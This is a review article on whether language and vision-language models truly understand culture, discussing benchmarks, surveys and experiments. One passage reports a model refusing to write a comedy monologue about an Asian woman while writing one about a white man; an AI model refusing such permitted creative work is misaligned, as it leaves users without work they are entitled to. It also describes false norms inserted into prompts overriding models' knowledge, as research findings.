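# Superficial cultural awareness in language and multimodal models

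## What cultural awareness means and what would count as understanding

In artificial intelligence research, *cultural awareness* is a model's ability to recognise when culture matters to a task and to interpret the task accordingly. Most of the research concerns language models, which learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to produce new text. A *vision-language model* takes both images and text and answers in text, so a user can show it a photograph of a meal and ask what the dish is. Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Models often do well when the task is to name a festival, a dish or a garment. Researchers disagree about how far the ability extends beyond naming, to what the people at the festival believe, expect and feel.

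### Culture, awareness and alignment

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have no agreed definition of culture. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications, adopts a working definition of culture as the ideas, language and practices that people in a society share and that develop through interaction. It draws on the anthropologist Leslie White, as does *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2024). In 1959, White located culture within people, as concepts, beliefs and traditions; between people, in their interactions; and outside people, in objects such as tools and works of art, which get their meaning from the interactions they belong to. Pawar and colleagues use voting as an illustration, since the meaning of casting a ballot depends on whether it happens in a democracy or an autocracy.

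A photograph shows the objects and perhaps a moment of the interaction, but not the beliefs. A model can therefore identify every *cultural artifact* in a picture (any nameable product or practice, such as a dish, garment, building or ritual) and still miss most of what White means by culture.

Experiments also need a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for culture, usually a country. Countries are coarse proxies because customs vary within them. Liu and colleagues mention tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north.

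For Pawar and colleagues, a culturally aware model first recognises the social context of a task and then interprets the task's elements in that context. Judging whether a remark is hate speech requires this because the answer depends on local norms, but solving an equation does not. *Cultural alignment* is the match between a model's answers and the beliefs, values and norms of a given group. Pawar and colleagues treat alignment as part of awareness, but a model could have one without the other. It might reproduce typical Japanese answers to a questionnaire about family duty and still fail to notice that the answer to a user's question about a funeral gift depends on where the funeral takes place. Liu and colleagues add that a model's replies to direct questions about norms do not always match its behaviour in conversation.

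The experiments test two kinds of ability. *Recognition* is naming or selecting the correct artifact, place or custom. *Cultural reasoning* is using cultural knowledge to infer what something means, or what people will think or do, in a particular situation.

### Hall's three levels

NLP researchers often turn to the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall for the difference between customs that people can describe and expectations that they follow without noticing. In *The Silent Language*, Hall (1959) distinguished three levels of culture by how people learn a behaviour and how conscious of it they are, and illustrated them with skiing. The *formal* level is tradition that people take for granted, teach by correcting mistakes and defend with strong feeling. In Grand Lake, Colorado, for example, everyone got about on skis in winter and nobody questioned it. People learn the *informal* level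 by imitation and practise it largely outside awareness. Weekend skiers from Denver had picked up the sport by watching others and could tell a beginner little more than to bend his knees and keep trying. The *technical* level is explicit, conscious and easy to write down. Analysts of films shot in the Alps broke the movements of expert skiers into components that an instructor could name and teach. Hall thought that any situation contains all three levels, with one dominant.

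Trainers often draw culture as an iceberg. Texas CASA's *The Iceberg Concept of Culture* (2020), for instance, puts food, dress and celebrations on the surface, and rules of conduct, notions of modesty and attitudes toward elders below it. The iceberg is a poor match for Hall's own view. He wrote that teachers had used it for an earlier theory with two levels, overt and covert culture, and that this theory soon proved inadequate. He also doubted that any part of culture is hidden from an observer who knows how to look.

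*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on Persian culture, nonetheless equates Hall's triad with the iceberg. It has questions for the technical and formal levels but leaves out the informal one, because unconscious behaviour is hard to capture in text and hard to collect from large populations. Hall met the same difficulty when he would ask Americans who were about to go abroad for the rule about using first names in the United States. They made a few vague attempts and then got stuck. If the people who follow a rule cannot state it, a benchmark writer will struggle to turn it into a question with a correct answer, and a high score on the other two levels does not show whether a model knows it.

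### One custom, four questions

Lunar New Year red envelopes are a compact example. According to *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (2019), a study of digital red packets, older relatives typically give these envelopes of money to children or unmarried young people, who wish them a happy new year. In southern China, the givers are typically married and the recipients unmarried. Suppose a user shows a vision-language model a photograph of a family gathering in Guangzhou and asks four questions about it.

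| Question | Reasonable answer | Could memory alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the red object? | A red envelope, *hongbao* in Mandarin | Yes, from captioned pictures |
| Who customarily gives one to whom? | Married or older relatives give them to children and unmarried younger people | Yes, from any encyclopaedia entry on the custom |
| A cousin in her late twenties hands envelopes to the children for the first time. What may the guests infer? | That she has probably married | Partly, if the training text mentions that people start giving after their wedding |
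| The host married last month. Her older, married aunt has not heard and thinks she is single. What will the aunt do? | Probably offer the host an envelope | Less easily, though the word "single" might be cue enough |

Naming the envelope is recognition, and stating the custom is recall of a sentence that appears on many web pages. We would expect *pattern matching* to produce correct answers to both. Pattern matching here means answering from surface associations in the training data or the test, so success does not carry over when those cues change.

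In the cousin's case, the model has to use the custom to infer a person's status from an act, and the conclusion is only probable. Employers also hand out red envelopes at New Year, and online packets no longer go only from older people to younger ones. If the same woman gives envelopes to the staff of her shop or sends one to a group chat, the guests learn little about whether she is married. A model that concluded she was married in all three cases would be repeating an association.

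The host is married, but the aunt believes she is single, so the right prediction is that the aunt will bring her an envelope. Reasoning from the aunt's belief requires *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others. However, a model could also reach the right answer because "single" and "envelope" often occur together. A tester can check for this by varying the question. An aunt who has heard about the wedding will probably bring nothing for the host. An unmarried schoolboy who believes the host is single will also bring nothing, because he is not a giver, and he will not expect an envelope from her, although she may well have one ready for him. If a model gets the whole set right, word association is a poor explanation for its answers.

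### Tests that could tell the two apart

In this literature's most testable sense, *understanding* is an ability shown by continuing to succeed when the form of a task changes and when new inferences are required. A short exam can satisfy us that a person understands a concept, but a model may need a more demanding test. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain this difference formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that classifies each relevant string of text as a valid use of the concept (1) or not (0). The correct interpretation is *c*, and *H* is the set of interpretations that people hold. *H* is small because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them must be *c*. A person who passes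 the keystone has therefore understood the concept. If *M*, the set of interpretations that models can have, equals *H*, the same exam is guaranteed to be valid for models. If models can go wrong in ways that no person does, a model may pass every keystone question and still misapply the concept elsewhere.

Asking for an explanation is the test of understanding that people trust most. Mancoridis and colleagues gave this test to seven models from 2024 and 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. The reported failure rate for judging whether an example was valid is 55%, on a scale where guessing scores 100%, so the raw error rate is about 27%. None of these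 concepts was a cultural custom, and later models may do better, but testers should still check whether a model can apply a custom it has explained. For example, after a model has explained who gives red envelopes, the tester could describe a schoolboy handing one to his married uncle and ask whether that fits the custom.

An easier check is to test the same content in different formats. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of 5,378 items on 53 countries and regions, presents each scenario as a multiple-choice question, as four true-or-false judgements that must all be right, and as an open-ended question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 92% on multiple choice to 53% on the true-or-false version, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 96% to 51%. Stricter scoring explains part of the fall, since a model that judged each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all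 four right only 52% of the time. It does not explain why Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell from 80% to under 1%, because random guessing would score about 6%. That model could evidently compare options but not assess them individually. In open-ended answers, the models rarely recommended something that broke a norm. They more often stayed neutral, and the leading models did so in 29% to 47% of cases involving strict norms. Neutrality may come from caution as well as ignorance.

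New situations test whether a model can apply what it knows as well as repeat it. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) gives an example from German history. Asking what Germans call 9 November requires recall, whereas a riddle about the date requires the solver to weigh several associations for each clue and find the answer that fits them all. PERCUL uses short stories that never name the custom. In one, a daughter comes home with the top mark in her class, and her mother fetches a small container, fills the room with fragrant smoke and circles her while reciting a prayer. The correct answer is that the mother burned *espand*, seeds of wild rue. "Mother lit an incense stick" is among the wrong answers, and partly correct options like this one misled models most consistently. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on surface details. However, the correct answer is still the name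 of an artifact, so the stories test whether models can identify it from clues more than whether they can reason about what the mother hoped or feared.

Removing the cultural cue from a test shows how much of a model's score depended on culture. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on 9,261 scenarios built from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should set it aside to open later. Given two options and the name of the country, the models chose correctly in 76% to 87% of cases. Without the country they chose correctly in 70% to 78%, so most of the score required no cultural information. Naming the country helped much more when the models answered freely, raising the share of appropriate answers from 40–52% to 58–75%.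 Answers given without a country were appropriate for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than for the rest of the world, so a correct answer about an American party may only reflect the model's default.

The ceiling for a model's score is how well people from the culture do on the same test. Persian laypeople scored 93% on PERCUL, against 81.7% for the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). People rarely agree completely, even on simple matters. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked annotators to answer in the units of measurement that a user from a given country would expect. Annotators who had lived in that country for at least five years did so a little over 85% of the time. Comparisons can also be unfair to models. *Agentic Large Language Models*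 (2026) notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while models receive neither. Some benchmarks don't base their answer keys on such comparisons. *CultureForest* and Arif and colleagues both take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website of country profiles, so a model can lose marks for an answer that many residents would accept. Some critics object to treating culture as a stock of facts at all.

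### Why one failure does not settle the matter

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of treating every failed test as proof that the competence is missing, when something incidental, such as an awkward task format, may have caused the failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the familiar example of models making mistakes about the letters in "strawberry" because they may receive the word as the chunks "str", "aw" and "berry", which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning.

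An experiment by Miao and colleagues shows the same thing with culture. They wrote conversations that only hint at the user's country, for example through a thermometer bought at Fnac.com or the format of a French phone number. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. After two hints, the models could name the country almost perfectly when asked, but they still often answered in the wrong units. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the best model in each family that could reason in steps closed the gap. Without that instruction, the picture questions had tested whether these models used what they could infer, so it would be wrong to treat their errors as a lack of knowledge.

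Arif and colleagues reached a similar result by intervening inside the models. They first added a false norm to the prompt, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of free-form answers that were appropriate fell to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, below the level with no cultural information. Then, on a separate sample, they blocked Llama and Gemma from attending to the false sentence while answering. Llama rose from 18% to 58% and Gemma from 14% to 67%, about their level with no norm in the prompt. The false sentence had overridden knowledge the models already had. This is a different fault from ignorance, though still a serious one in a system that reads unreliable documents.

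Excuses of this kind need evidence too. *Deflating Deflationism* allows us to keep crediting a model with a capacity after it fails a test only if something else explains the failure better than the lack of that capacity. A tester can check by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. In the units experiment, a clear gap remained for the smaller Qwen and Gemma models even with step-by-step instructions, and Miao and colleagues infer a real limitation. The same procedure would work for a model that wrongly predicts that the aunt will bring no envelope. The tester could state the custom in the prompt, in case the model doesn't know it, and then ask what the aunt believes before asking what she will do. If the prediction is still wrong, missing knowledge of the custom is no longer a good explanation.

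## What a survey of over 300 papers says, and what it is cited for

The definition of cultural awareness given above comes from Pawar and colleagues, who reviewed more than 300 papers on culture in language and multimodal models. They released the survey as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in *Computational Linguistics* in September 2025. A later benchmark paper cites the survey for the stronger claim that the field often treats culture as an afterthought and that many systems only match surface patterns. The survey is a good guide to how researchers test models but much weaker evidence about how developers build them, mainly because of how Pawar and colleagues selected papers.

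### How papers got into the survey

The published version follows PRISMA, a set of guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. Pawar and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology (the main archive of NLP papers), arXiv and Semantic Scholar for papers that combined a word such as "cultural" with a term such as "benchmark" or "language models". They dropped papers containing "agriculture" or "cell", which are usually about farming or biology. They then searched by the names of the world's languages, and again by countries and continents, to catch papers such as KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias whose title doesn't mention culture. The team followed up references and read titles, abstracts and introductions to remove irrelevant papers. They also screened the papers with language models and checked by hand any that this screening would have added. The 2024 preprint covered methods of making models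 more culturally aware only from after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, while the published version includes methods going back to 2018.

This is a thorough way to find research on culture, but it does not sample AI development as a whole. The search would have missed a report on a new model that never mentions culture. Pawar and colleagues also removed papers that mentioned cultural inclusion only in a statement of broader impact, without discussing how to achieve it. Papers of these two kinds are the most likely to treat culture as an afterthought, and the survey cannot show how many there are.

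### Text, pictures, sound and video

Most of the survey covers text. Its text benchmarks fall into eight groups: academic knowledge, commonsense knowledge, social values, norms and morals, bias and stereotypes, toxicity and safety, emotion, and linguistics. The vision research covers models that answer in words and models that produce pictures. Image generators seem to have a default culture, much as the language models did in the experiment by Arif and colleagues. Pawar and colleagues describe a study in which people judged pictures from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When the prompt named no country, participants from 25 of 27 countries found the pictures less representative of artifacts from their own country.

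Research on sound mostly concerns music recommendation and emotion in speech, and research on video concentrates on emotion and harmful content. Studies of day-to-day interaction are often missing. For two large collections of Asian speech, researchers typically asked people questions and recorded the replies, which may not capture ordinary conversation. Web photographs are skewed because people upload attractive pictures more readily than pictures of everyday objects.

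These gaps matter because the rules that Hall called informal, such as when Americans use first names, show up in how people treat one another but seldom in what they write. A model trained on captioned festival photographs has had little chance to learn them, and a benchmark built from the same photographs will not reveal the problem.

### What the tests ask

Pawar and colleagues counted the formats in benchmark papers on academic and commonsense knowledge from 2022 to 2024, and found that most relied on multiple choice. In one of their examples, the model must pick the most common herb or spice in Greek dishes from four options, including oregano. In a true-or-false example, it must judge whether married people give red envelopes to unmarried people at Chinese New Year. This is nearly the same as the second question about the family in Guangzhou, which required only recall. Only the long-answer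 example requires an explanation. The model must explain why someone who walks home late at night should throw a stone as far as possible before going indoors, though its training data may include the reason in a collection of folklore.

Some benchmarks also test less cultural knowledge than their names suggest. Researchers in many countries have built local versions of MMLU, a large set of exam questions focused mainly on the United States. All use multiple choice, and many of their questions come from subjects such as mathematics, where answers are the same everywhere. Pawar and colleagues report that about 58% of questions are culture-specific in the Arabic version, 46% in the Indonesian, 25% in the Chinese and 20% in the Korean. A model could therefore score about 80% on the Korean benchmark without correctly answering any of the culture-specific questions.

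By 2024, researchers had begun to test reasoning, although such work was in the minority. A benchmark on Taiwan's Hakka culture requires a model to apply and evaluate knowledge as well as recall it. In an Indonesian benchmark, the model must identify the likely cause or effect of an event in questions that use local customs and terms. A dataset of Chinese and American dialogues has turn-by-turn labels for where speakers follow or break a social norm.

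Longer answers could reveal more, but they are harder to grade. Most researchers use either human graders, who are slow and expensive, or another language model. Pawar and colleagues warn that these methods lack culturally specific evaluation. A judge model that lacks information about a custom may well give a high score to a fluent but mistaken explanation of it.

### Which languages and countries the tests cover

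Pawar and colleagues labelled the languages and countries in the benchmarks by hand. English is the most common language, and Chinese, Spanish and German are also common. To compare the rest, they used a scale from 0 to 5, where a higher number means more data exists in the language. Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili have received more attention than others at their levels. Among languages at level 2 or below, only Swahili has more than seven studies.

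Coverage of countries is similarly uneven, with most studies on rich Western countries, East Asia, Indonesia or India, and few on Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe or Central Asia. Studies that include neglected countries often draw on Wikipedia or on global questionnaires such as the World Values Survey. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text, so a model may already have been trained on the answers. Tests of values cover many countries by using global questionnaires, but they usually treat each country as a single unit. Most tests of social norms are in English.

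Pawar and colleagues counted only countries that a paper named, so a study of "the Arab world" adds nothing to the total for Egypt or Morocco. They also counted regional cultures under their countries. Still, the differences between countries are too large for these choices to explain, and they make general statements about models and culture risky. For much of Central Asia, there is little evidence of whether models succeed or fail.

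### Where the word "afterthought" comes from

In *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025) introduce CulturalToM-VQA, a benchmark about what people in cultural scenes believe and feel. To explain why the field needs it, they cite Pawar and colleagues as documenting that cultural awareness is "often treated superficially or as an afterthought", and add that many systems fail to get beyond surface-level pattern matching.

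The words "afterthought", "superficial" and "pattern matching" do not appear in the body or appendix of the published survey. Al Nazi and colleagues cite the 2024 preprint, but the wording seems to be their own. Their summary may still be fair. The survey's closest passages are in its last part.

| Topic of the passage | What Pawar and colleagues write | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics of alignment | Adapted models score higher on tasks that depend on culture, but it is unclear whether they have gained cultural knowledge or picked up "surface level features" of the datasets | Models, with the question left open |
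| Ethics of alignment | Models often use cultural information badly when domain experts evaluate them, as in studies of comedy and mental health support | Models |
| Human–computer interaction | Before deployment, people rarely evaluate whether a system's output will mislead or anger users in a particular setting | Testing by developers and others |
| Future research | Multiple-choice tests cover a predefined set of knowledge and focus on explicit norms | Tests |

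The later summary combines three separate claims: that developers add culture late, that tests are shallow, and that models do not understand culture. The survey supports the claim about tests well, because Pawar and colleagues state it directly and their count of formats is consistent with it.

However, weak tests also make it harder to show that models do not understand. A model that picks oregano may or may not know when a Greek cook would leave it out, and its answer does not show which. If most benchmarks are like this, a high score is poor evidence of understanding and no evidence of pattern matching.

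Pawar and colleagues suggest that models adapted for tasks such as detecting offensive language or converting recipes between cuisines may improve by learning surface features. For instance, a classifier might learn that a certain slang word usually carries the label "offensive" in the dataset, without learning why the word offends. Al Nazi and colleagues summarize this possibility as a finding about many systems.

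The survey also includes firmer evidence, which is mixed. One study found that most models changed their answers about as much in response to non-cultural cues as to cultural ones, which suggests that some apparent cultural sensitivity is just sensitivity to the prompt. But Pawar and colleagues also cite several papers in which further training enabled models to reason effectively across cultures in conversation. In another test, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model from 2023, identified more cultural concepts in pictures than people did but wrote worse captions than people in languages with little training data.

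### Comedians and chatbot users

The survey's most vivid evidence that models misuse cultural information comes from studies of comedy and mental health support. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and used ChatGPT-3.5. The other ten joined online and chose between ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. Participants wrote with a model for about 45 minutes, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience in groups. The average score was 54.6 out of 100 on an index of support for creative work, where 50 counts as mediocre.

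Many participants disliked the jokes, and six called the output bland or generic. When they asked for material about other cultures, the models made only shallow adjustments. One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages and still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another comedian set a scene in Sweden and got names that were not typically Swedish.

The Swedish example does not fit the idea that models handle the superficial parts of a culture well and fail at the deeper ones, because names are among the most superficial parts. ChatGPT could almost certainly have listed Swedish names on request. The fault looks more like the one Miao and colleagues found with units of measurement, where models could identify a user's country but did not act on it.

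Safety training probably explains some of the other failures. One participant reported that the model refused to write a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. Such a refusal is a problem for an Asian comedian, but it is weak evidence about the model's cultural knowledge. Pawar and colleagues write that the output was generic, especially when it concerned non-dominant cultures. Mirowski and colleagues did not measure this difference, and participants who generated text in languages other than English, or in several languages, rated the tools higher, though with 20 people that may be chance.

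For the mental health study, *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people who had turned to chatbots for support, none of them domain experts in the usual sense. They deliberately recruited people from every inhabited continent, and each interview lasted about an hour. Several participants, all given pseudonyms, described advice that did not suit their lives. Umar, in Nigeria, said that ChatGPT suggested going to a therapist, whereas the first thing Nigerians would tell him is to pray. Aditi, in India, received advice that took no account of how her family differed from a Western one. Jiho, in South Korea, said that using ChatGPT was like chatting with someone in California who was helpful but poor at reflecting Korean culture.

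For Mina, also in South Korea, the American outlook was an advantage. She is bisexual, her parents made discriminatory remarks, and she expected ChatGPT to be more inclusive because of its American background. A model that more closely matched her country's majority view might have served her worse. This is a problem for any measure of cultural alignment that uses country as a proxy for culture.

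The interviews are good evidence that users found the advice unsuitable, but they do not establish why the chatbots gave it. In the remarks that Song and colleagues quote, Umar does not mention whether he had told ChatGPT where he lived. A developer might also want a chatbot to recommend professional help in every country, as a precaution. A tester could check whether the model knows the custom by describing Umar's situation and asking what a friend in Nigeria would probably advise. Both studies concern chatbots from around 2023, so their results may not hold for current models.

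### Whether developers add culture late

In the survey's account of training, developers usually address culture late, in the literal sense that they start from an existing model. Pawar and colleagues name only three models trained from scratch on culturally relevant text: HyperCLOVA X for Korean, PersianLLaMA for Persian and JASMINE for Arabic. Many more teams trained an existing model further, either on raw text from the culture or on examples of instructions and good replies.

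But how late developers address culture in training is a poor measure of how much they care about it. Pawar and colleagues attribute the late timing to the cost of training from scratch, which means setting all of a model's parameters using an enormous amount of text. A team that adapts an existing model for Basque or Romanian speakers has made culture the purpose of its project. The summary would be fairer as a criticism of whoever built the original model, but the survey contains little about what those developers considered.

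The passage on deployment comes closer to criticizing developers. Pawar and colleagues borrow a framework with three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, how it affects the people who use it, and how it affects society. They found that most cultural research stays on the first layer. For the second, they cite an ethnographic study in which image generators sped up artists' work but limited their creative exploration and handled local styles and architecture badly. They say such evaluation is rare before deployment. This seems plausible, but they don't count what companies do, and a search of published papers would miss unpublished tests. The claim also concerns only this kind of evaluation, so it could be true of a developer that tests a model's cultural knowledge at length but never watches how people in Lagos use it.

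Developers' own publications are better evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, in 12 languages and ten subject areas. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and artists, who wrote the questions directly in those languages rather than translating them from English. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks the answer against weighted criteria that an expert wrote for that question. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns. OpenAI says that top models already score near the ceiling on existing multilingual benchmarks, and that most of these test translation or use multiple choice. At least one leading developer therefore shares Pawar and colleagues' view of the tests.

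IndQA is less clear evidence for or against the word "afterthought". Recruiting 261 experts is a serious effort, but OpenAI announced the benchmark three years after it released ChatGPT, when India was already ChatGPT's second-largest market. IndQA also measures models that OpenAI has already trained, and the announcement describes no role for Indian culture in training them. OpenAI plans similar benchmarks for other regions and intends to use IndQA to track improvement over time.

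OpenAI tested each question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. Low scores are partly due to this filter, so they do not show how often a model would fail on the questions Indian users ordinarily ask. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may disadvantage its own models relative to other companies' models.

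One benchmark from one company cannot show how common such testing is. To show that developers often treat culture as an afterthought, someone would have to review the reports that companies publish with new models, count how many include a cultural test, and check whether the test took place before release and whether the results changed anything. Pawar and colleagues did not attempt this, and Al Nazi and colleagues cite no one else for the claim.

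## What other surveys find about how culture is defined and tested

Other researchers have reviewed much of the same work as Pawar and colleagues and sorted it differently. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, examined 90 papers from 2020 to 2024, almost all of which questioned language models and compared the answers. Liu and colleagues started with 336 papers from the leading NLP venues and kept 127, leaving out those that only analysed or probed models. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, classified 105 text datasets from 104 papers. In the most recent review, *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) drew together more than 50 papers on culture and multilingual models.

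The samples are not directly comparable. Adilazuarda and colleagues mostly counted the kind of paper that Liu and colleagues left out. Liu and colleagues also say their review is not systematic, and Bagheri Nezhad, who chose papers as representative, says the review is neither a meta-analysis nor an exhaustive survey. Wu and colleagues adapted their categories from Adilazuarda and colleagues, and Bagheri Nezhad cites all three earlier reviews, so the four are not independent, and a point they all agree on has fewer than four separate confirmations.

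### Proxies in place of definitions

Adilazuarda and colleagues report that none of the 90 papers they surveyed explicitly defined culture. Some offered a very broad description, such as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from another. A description that broad doesn't help researchers decide whether to test a model on weddings, jokes or attitudes to tax. In practice, researchers made that decision when they chose a dataset, so Adilazuarda and colleagues treat the datasets as proxies for culture.

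They divide these proxies into two kinds. *Demographic proxies* identify the people, for instance by country, language, religion, age or class. *Semantic proxies* identify the topic, such as food, kinship or values. A study of Indonesian festivals uses one of each.

Region and language are the most common demographic proxies. Among the 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. The pattern is stronger in the datasets that Wu and colleagues classified, where 80 of 105 (76%) define the group by region and 61 (58%) by language. Far fewer use gender (13), socioeconomic status (12), religion (8) or ethnicity (7). Wu and colleagues report 37.9% for region and 28.9% for language as shares of the datasets, but these are shares of the 211 labels they assigned. Because one dataset can have several labels, these percentages understate how many datasets use each proxy.

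A test that defines people only by country can miss the divisions that matter most within that country. Adilazuarda and colleagues give the example of caste, which they think researchers have neglected because the list of demographic proxies follows Western debates about diversity and inclusion.

Wu and colleagues describe an exercise by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the organisation Humane Intelligence, in which 362 experts examined four language models in nine Asian countries and recorded 3,222 instances of cultural bias. One model attributed higher crime rates to Chinatown and Little India in Singapore. Only six of the 105 datasets cover Singapore, and none of them defines groups by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. A developer who tested a model on all six would therefore be unlikely to find that stereotype.

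### Which parts of culture researchers test

Of the 90 papers in the 2024 review, 55 used a semantic proxy, and 25 of those used emotions and values. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this choice partly to the convenience of questionnaires such as the World Values Survey, which supply ready-made questions and human answers, and partly to growing interest in AI ethics. They found no cultural studies of quantity, time, kinship, spatial relations or the body. They also found none on *aboutness*, the subjects people in a culture consider worth raising, and say it is unclear how to build a dataset for it.

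The closest Adilazuarda and colleagues came to pronouns was a study of Hindi, whose speakers choose pronouns according to the social situation. ChatGPT had learned a simplistic version of these conventions. Adilazuarda and colleagues compare this version to what anthropologists call a *thin description*, an outsider's account of what people do. A *thick description* also includes how those people explain the situation and their behaviour. Pronoun conventions are hard to test with a questionnaire, like the American rule about first names that Hall asked about.

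Liu and colleagues divide culture more finely, into eleven elements. The table shows how many papers they list under each element, with some papers appearing under several.

| Branch | Element | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Values | Beauty standards | 40 |
| Ideas | Norms and morals | Obedience to parents | 19 |
| Ideas | Knowledge | Local farming methods | 15 |
| Ideas | Concepts | Particular dishes and holidays | 15 |
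| Ideas | Artifacts | Poems and films | 6 |
| Language | Dialects | African American English | 9 |
| Language | Styles, registers and genres | Slang | 5 |
| Social life | Context | Speaking at a wedding | 9 |
| Social life | Relationship | Father and son | 5 |
| Social life | Demographics | Income | 5 |
| Social life | Communicative goals | Apologising | 3 |

Values are again the most studied element, but 23 of the 40 papers on them are about bias, a long-standing topic in NLP. Few papers cover the social elements. All nine papers under context also appear under norms, so researchers have mainly studied how the setting of a conversation changes the rules of conduct. Only three papers deal with communicative goals, although cultures differ in how people make requests, when they apologise and whether they refuse with a plain "no". Liu and colleagues add that few resources on norms cover cultures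 other than Western, Chinese and Indian ones.

Wu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about values. Only 9 of their 105 datasets (9%) concern emotions and values, while 59 (56%) concern social and political relations, 49 (47%) concern speech and language, and 19 concern food and drink. Much of the disagreement is probably about labels, because they put social norms, moral norms and religious beliefs under social and political relations. It also matters whether a survey counts datasets or papers, because ten teams that give the same questionnaire to ten models produce ten papers but use only one dataset.

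The three classifications label COPAL-ID, a set of Indonesian reasoning questions, differently. Adilazuarda and colleagues list it under emotions and values, and Liu and colleagues list it under knowledge. Wu and colleagues give it six labels, including food, animals and the physical world, but not emotions and values. Adilazuarda and colleagues reported finding no studies on aspects of the physical world, even though their sample included COPAL-ID, so at least part of that gap depends on who labelled the studies.

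Labelling was difficult even within one team. Two members of Wu and colleagues' team labelled every dataset independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.45 for the cultural group and 0.57 for the cultural element. They settled most differences by discussion, and a third member decided the rest. Large contrasts, such as 80 datasets for region against 8 for religion, would remain even if many datasets were relabelled, but a contrast between 5 datasets and 7 might not.

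### One question under four schemes

Adilazuarda and colleagues reproduce a typical test question, based on the World Values Survey. It asks whether people in a named country believe that claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is never justifiable, always justifiable or something in between. The schemes would classify this question as follows.

| Review | Classification |
|---|---|
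| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Region as the demographic proxy, emotions and values as the semantic proxy, with a choice from fixed options |
| Liu and colleagues | Values, though their definitions also allow norms and morals, or knowledge |
| Wu and colleagues | Region as the group, emotions and values as the element, with the third label depending on how the tester scores it |
| Bagheri Nezhad | A closed survey question that uses country and stated values as proxies |

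The second row needs explaining because Liu and colleagues discuss the World Values Survey under values, yet the question is about whether something is justifiable, which is plainly an ethical judgement. They distinguish values from norms and morals on the ground that values need not involve such a judgement. The question is also about what people in a country believe, which is a matter of fact, so a model could answer it by recalling the published survey results, just as it could recall a capital city.

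Small changes of wording would clearly put the question in one category. "What share of Danes said that this is never justifiable?" tests knowledge. "Would Danes disapprove of a neighbour who did this?" is about a norm. "Is this justifiable?", with no country named, elicits the model's own value judgement. A model might do well on the first and badly on the others, so a count of "values" datasets can combine tests of different abilities.

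The third label used by Wu and colleagues, which they call *awareness scope*, concerns how many answers a test accepts as reflecting the culture. Suppose that 60% of people in a country answer "never", 30% choose the middle option and 10% answer "always". A *majority-focused* test treats "never" as the correct answer. A *diversity-aware* test compares the model's whole spread of answers with the population's. One measure for this is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* is the population's distribution, *Q* is the model's and *M* is the average of the two, the distance is

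√(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)),

where each sum runs over the possible answers and an answer with zero probability adds nothing. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. A model that says "never" every time is at a distance of about 0.49 from this population. A model that divides its answers 50%, 35% and 15% is at about 0.09. Both would get full marks from a majority-focused test that looked only at each model's most frequent answer.

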